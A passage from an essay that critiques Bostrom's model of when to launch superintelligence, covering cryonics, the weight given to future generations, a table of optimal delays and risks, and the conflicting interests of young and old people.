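A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applied the same arithmetic to cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. The commenter argued that someone who would accept a 97% risk of death for 1,400 years of life should also be willing to try a procedure with a 97% chance of failing, especially since its failure would kill nobody else. Bostrom replied that existing methods may already work, but that hardly anyone uses them. Their unpopularity is a practical obstacle and also suggests that many people value a much longer life less than his model assumes.

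### People who are not yet born

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive today. If future generations count too, delaying AI endangers them only if something else might cause extinction first, because deaths from old age don't threaten humanity's survival. The natural extinction rate then matters because it is part of that risk.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching an advanced AI with the other risks humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

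The next table shows how much the result depends on whose interests are counted. It assumes that a launch today carries a 20% risk of extinction and that research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The rows for future generations are based only on humanity's chance of survival.

| Who counts, and the yearly danger of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% die (Bostrom's assumption) | 8 months | 19% |
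| People now alive, 0.76% die (the actual rate) | 11 years | 6% |
| Future generations, 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Future generations, natural extinction alone at 1 in 87,000 | 71 years | 0.01% |

Natural extinction is too rare to justify hurrying. Nuclear war or engineered disease might be more likely, so the third row uses a much higher risk, though nobody knows the right number. People alive now would also lose a lot from the longer waits. At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year delay, and an earlier launch might have saved some of them.

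People who care about their own lives as well as the future can still want a delay. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk and the same rate of progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, even at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, and these people could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

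Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's existence on a slim hope of immortality. Defenders of the narrow count replied that most people do put their living relatives far ahead of distant descendants. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked a simple question about extinction did not find it uniquely bad. But giving future people less weight is different from giving them none, and in the rerun even a modest concern for them can change the answer by a decade. Bostrom said in the same discussion that he wouldn't argue that the narrow view is correct, and that he meant to study one part of a more complicated question.

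### Patients who would refuse

A heart patient can refuse risky surgery, but nobody could opt out of the risk from launching a superintelligence. People's interests in when to launch conflict even if each cares only about living longer. A healthy 20-year-old already has a 0.07% yearly risk of death, the same rate the model assumes after a successful launch. While she stays young, waiting doesn't expose her to a higher yearly risk than a successful launch would, so she should favour a delay for any improvement in safety. Someone over 90 has about a 20% chance of dying within the year. If the launch also carries a 20% risk, waiting a year can't improve his chances even if research removes that risk completely, because he has only an 80% chance of living until the launch.

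Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off, who include the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't give the old a right to gamble with the lives of the young. Many people also want things that life expectancy doesn't measure. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that many people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He also complained that in the surgery analogy a planner makes the decision instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that one can analyse a patient's options without claiming the right to choose for him.

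Kulveit also predicted that people would drop the qualifications and remember only that faster is better. In the newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarized the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

A person's own prospects may not decide what risk he will accept, either. Häggström, who tells the taxi story in *full speed ahead*, is 58 and so has more to gain from an early launch than most people alive. But he reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.
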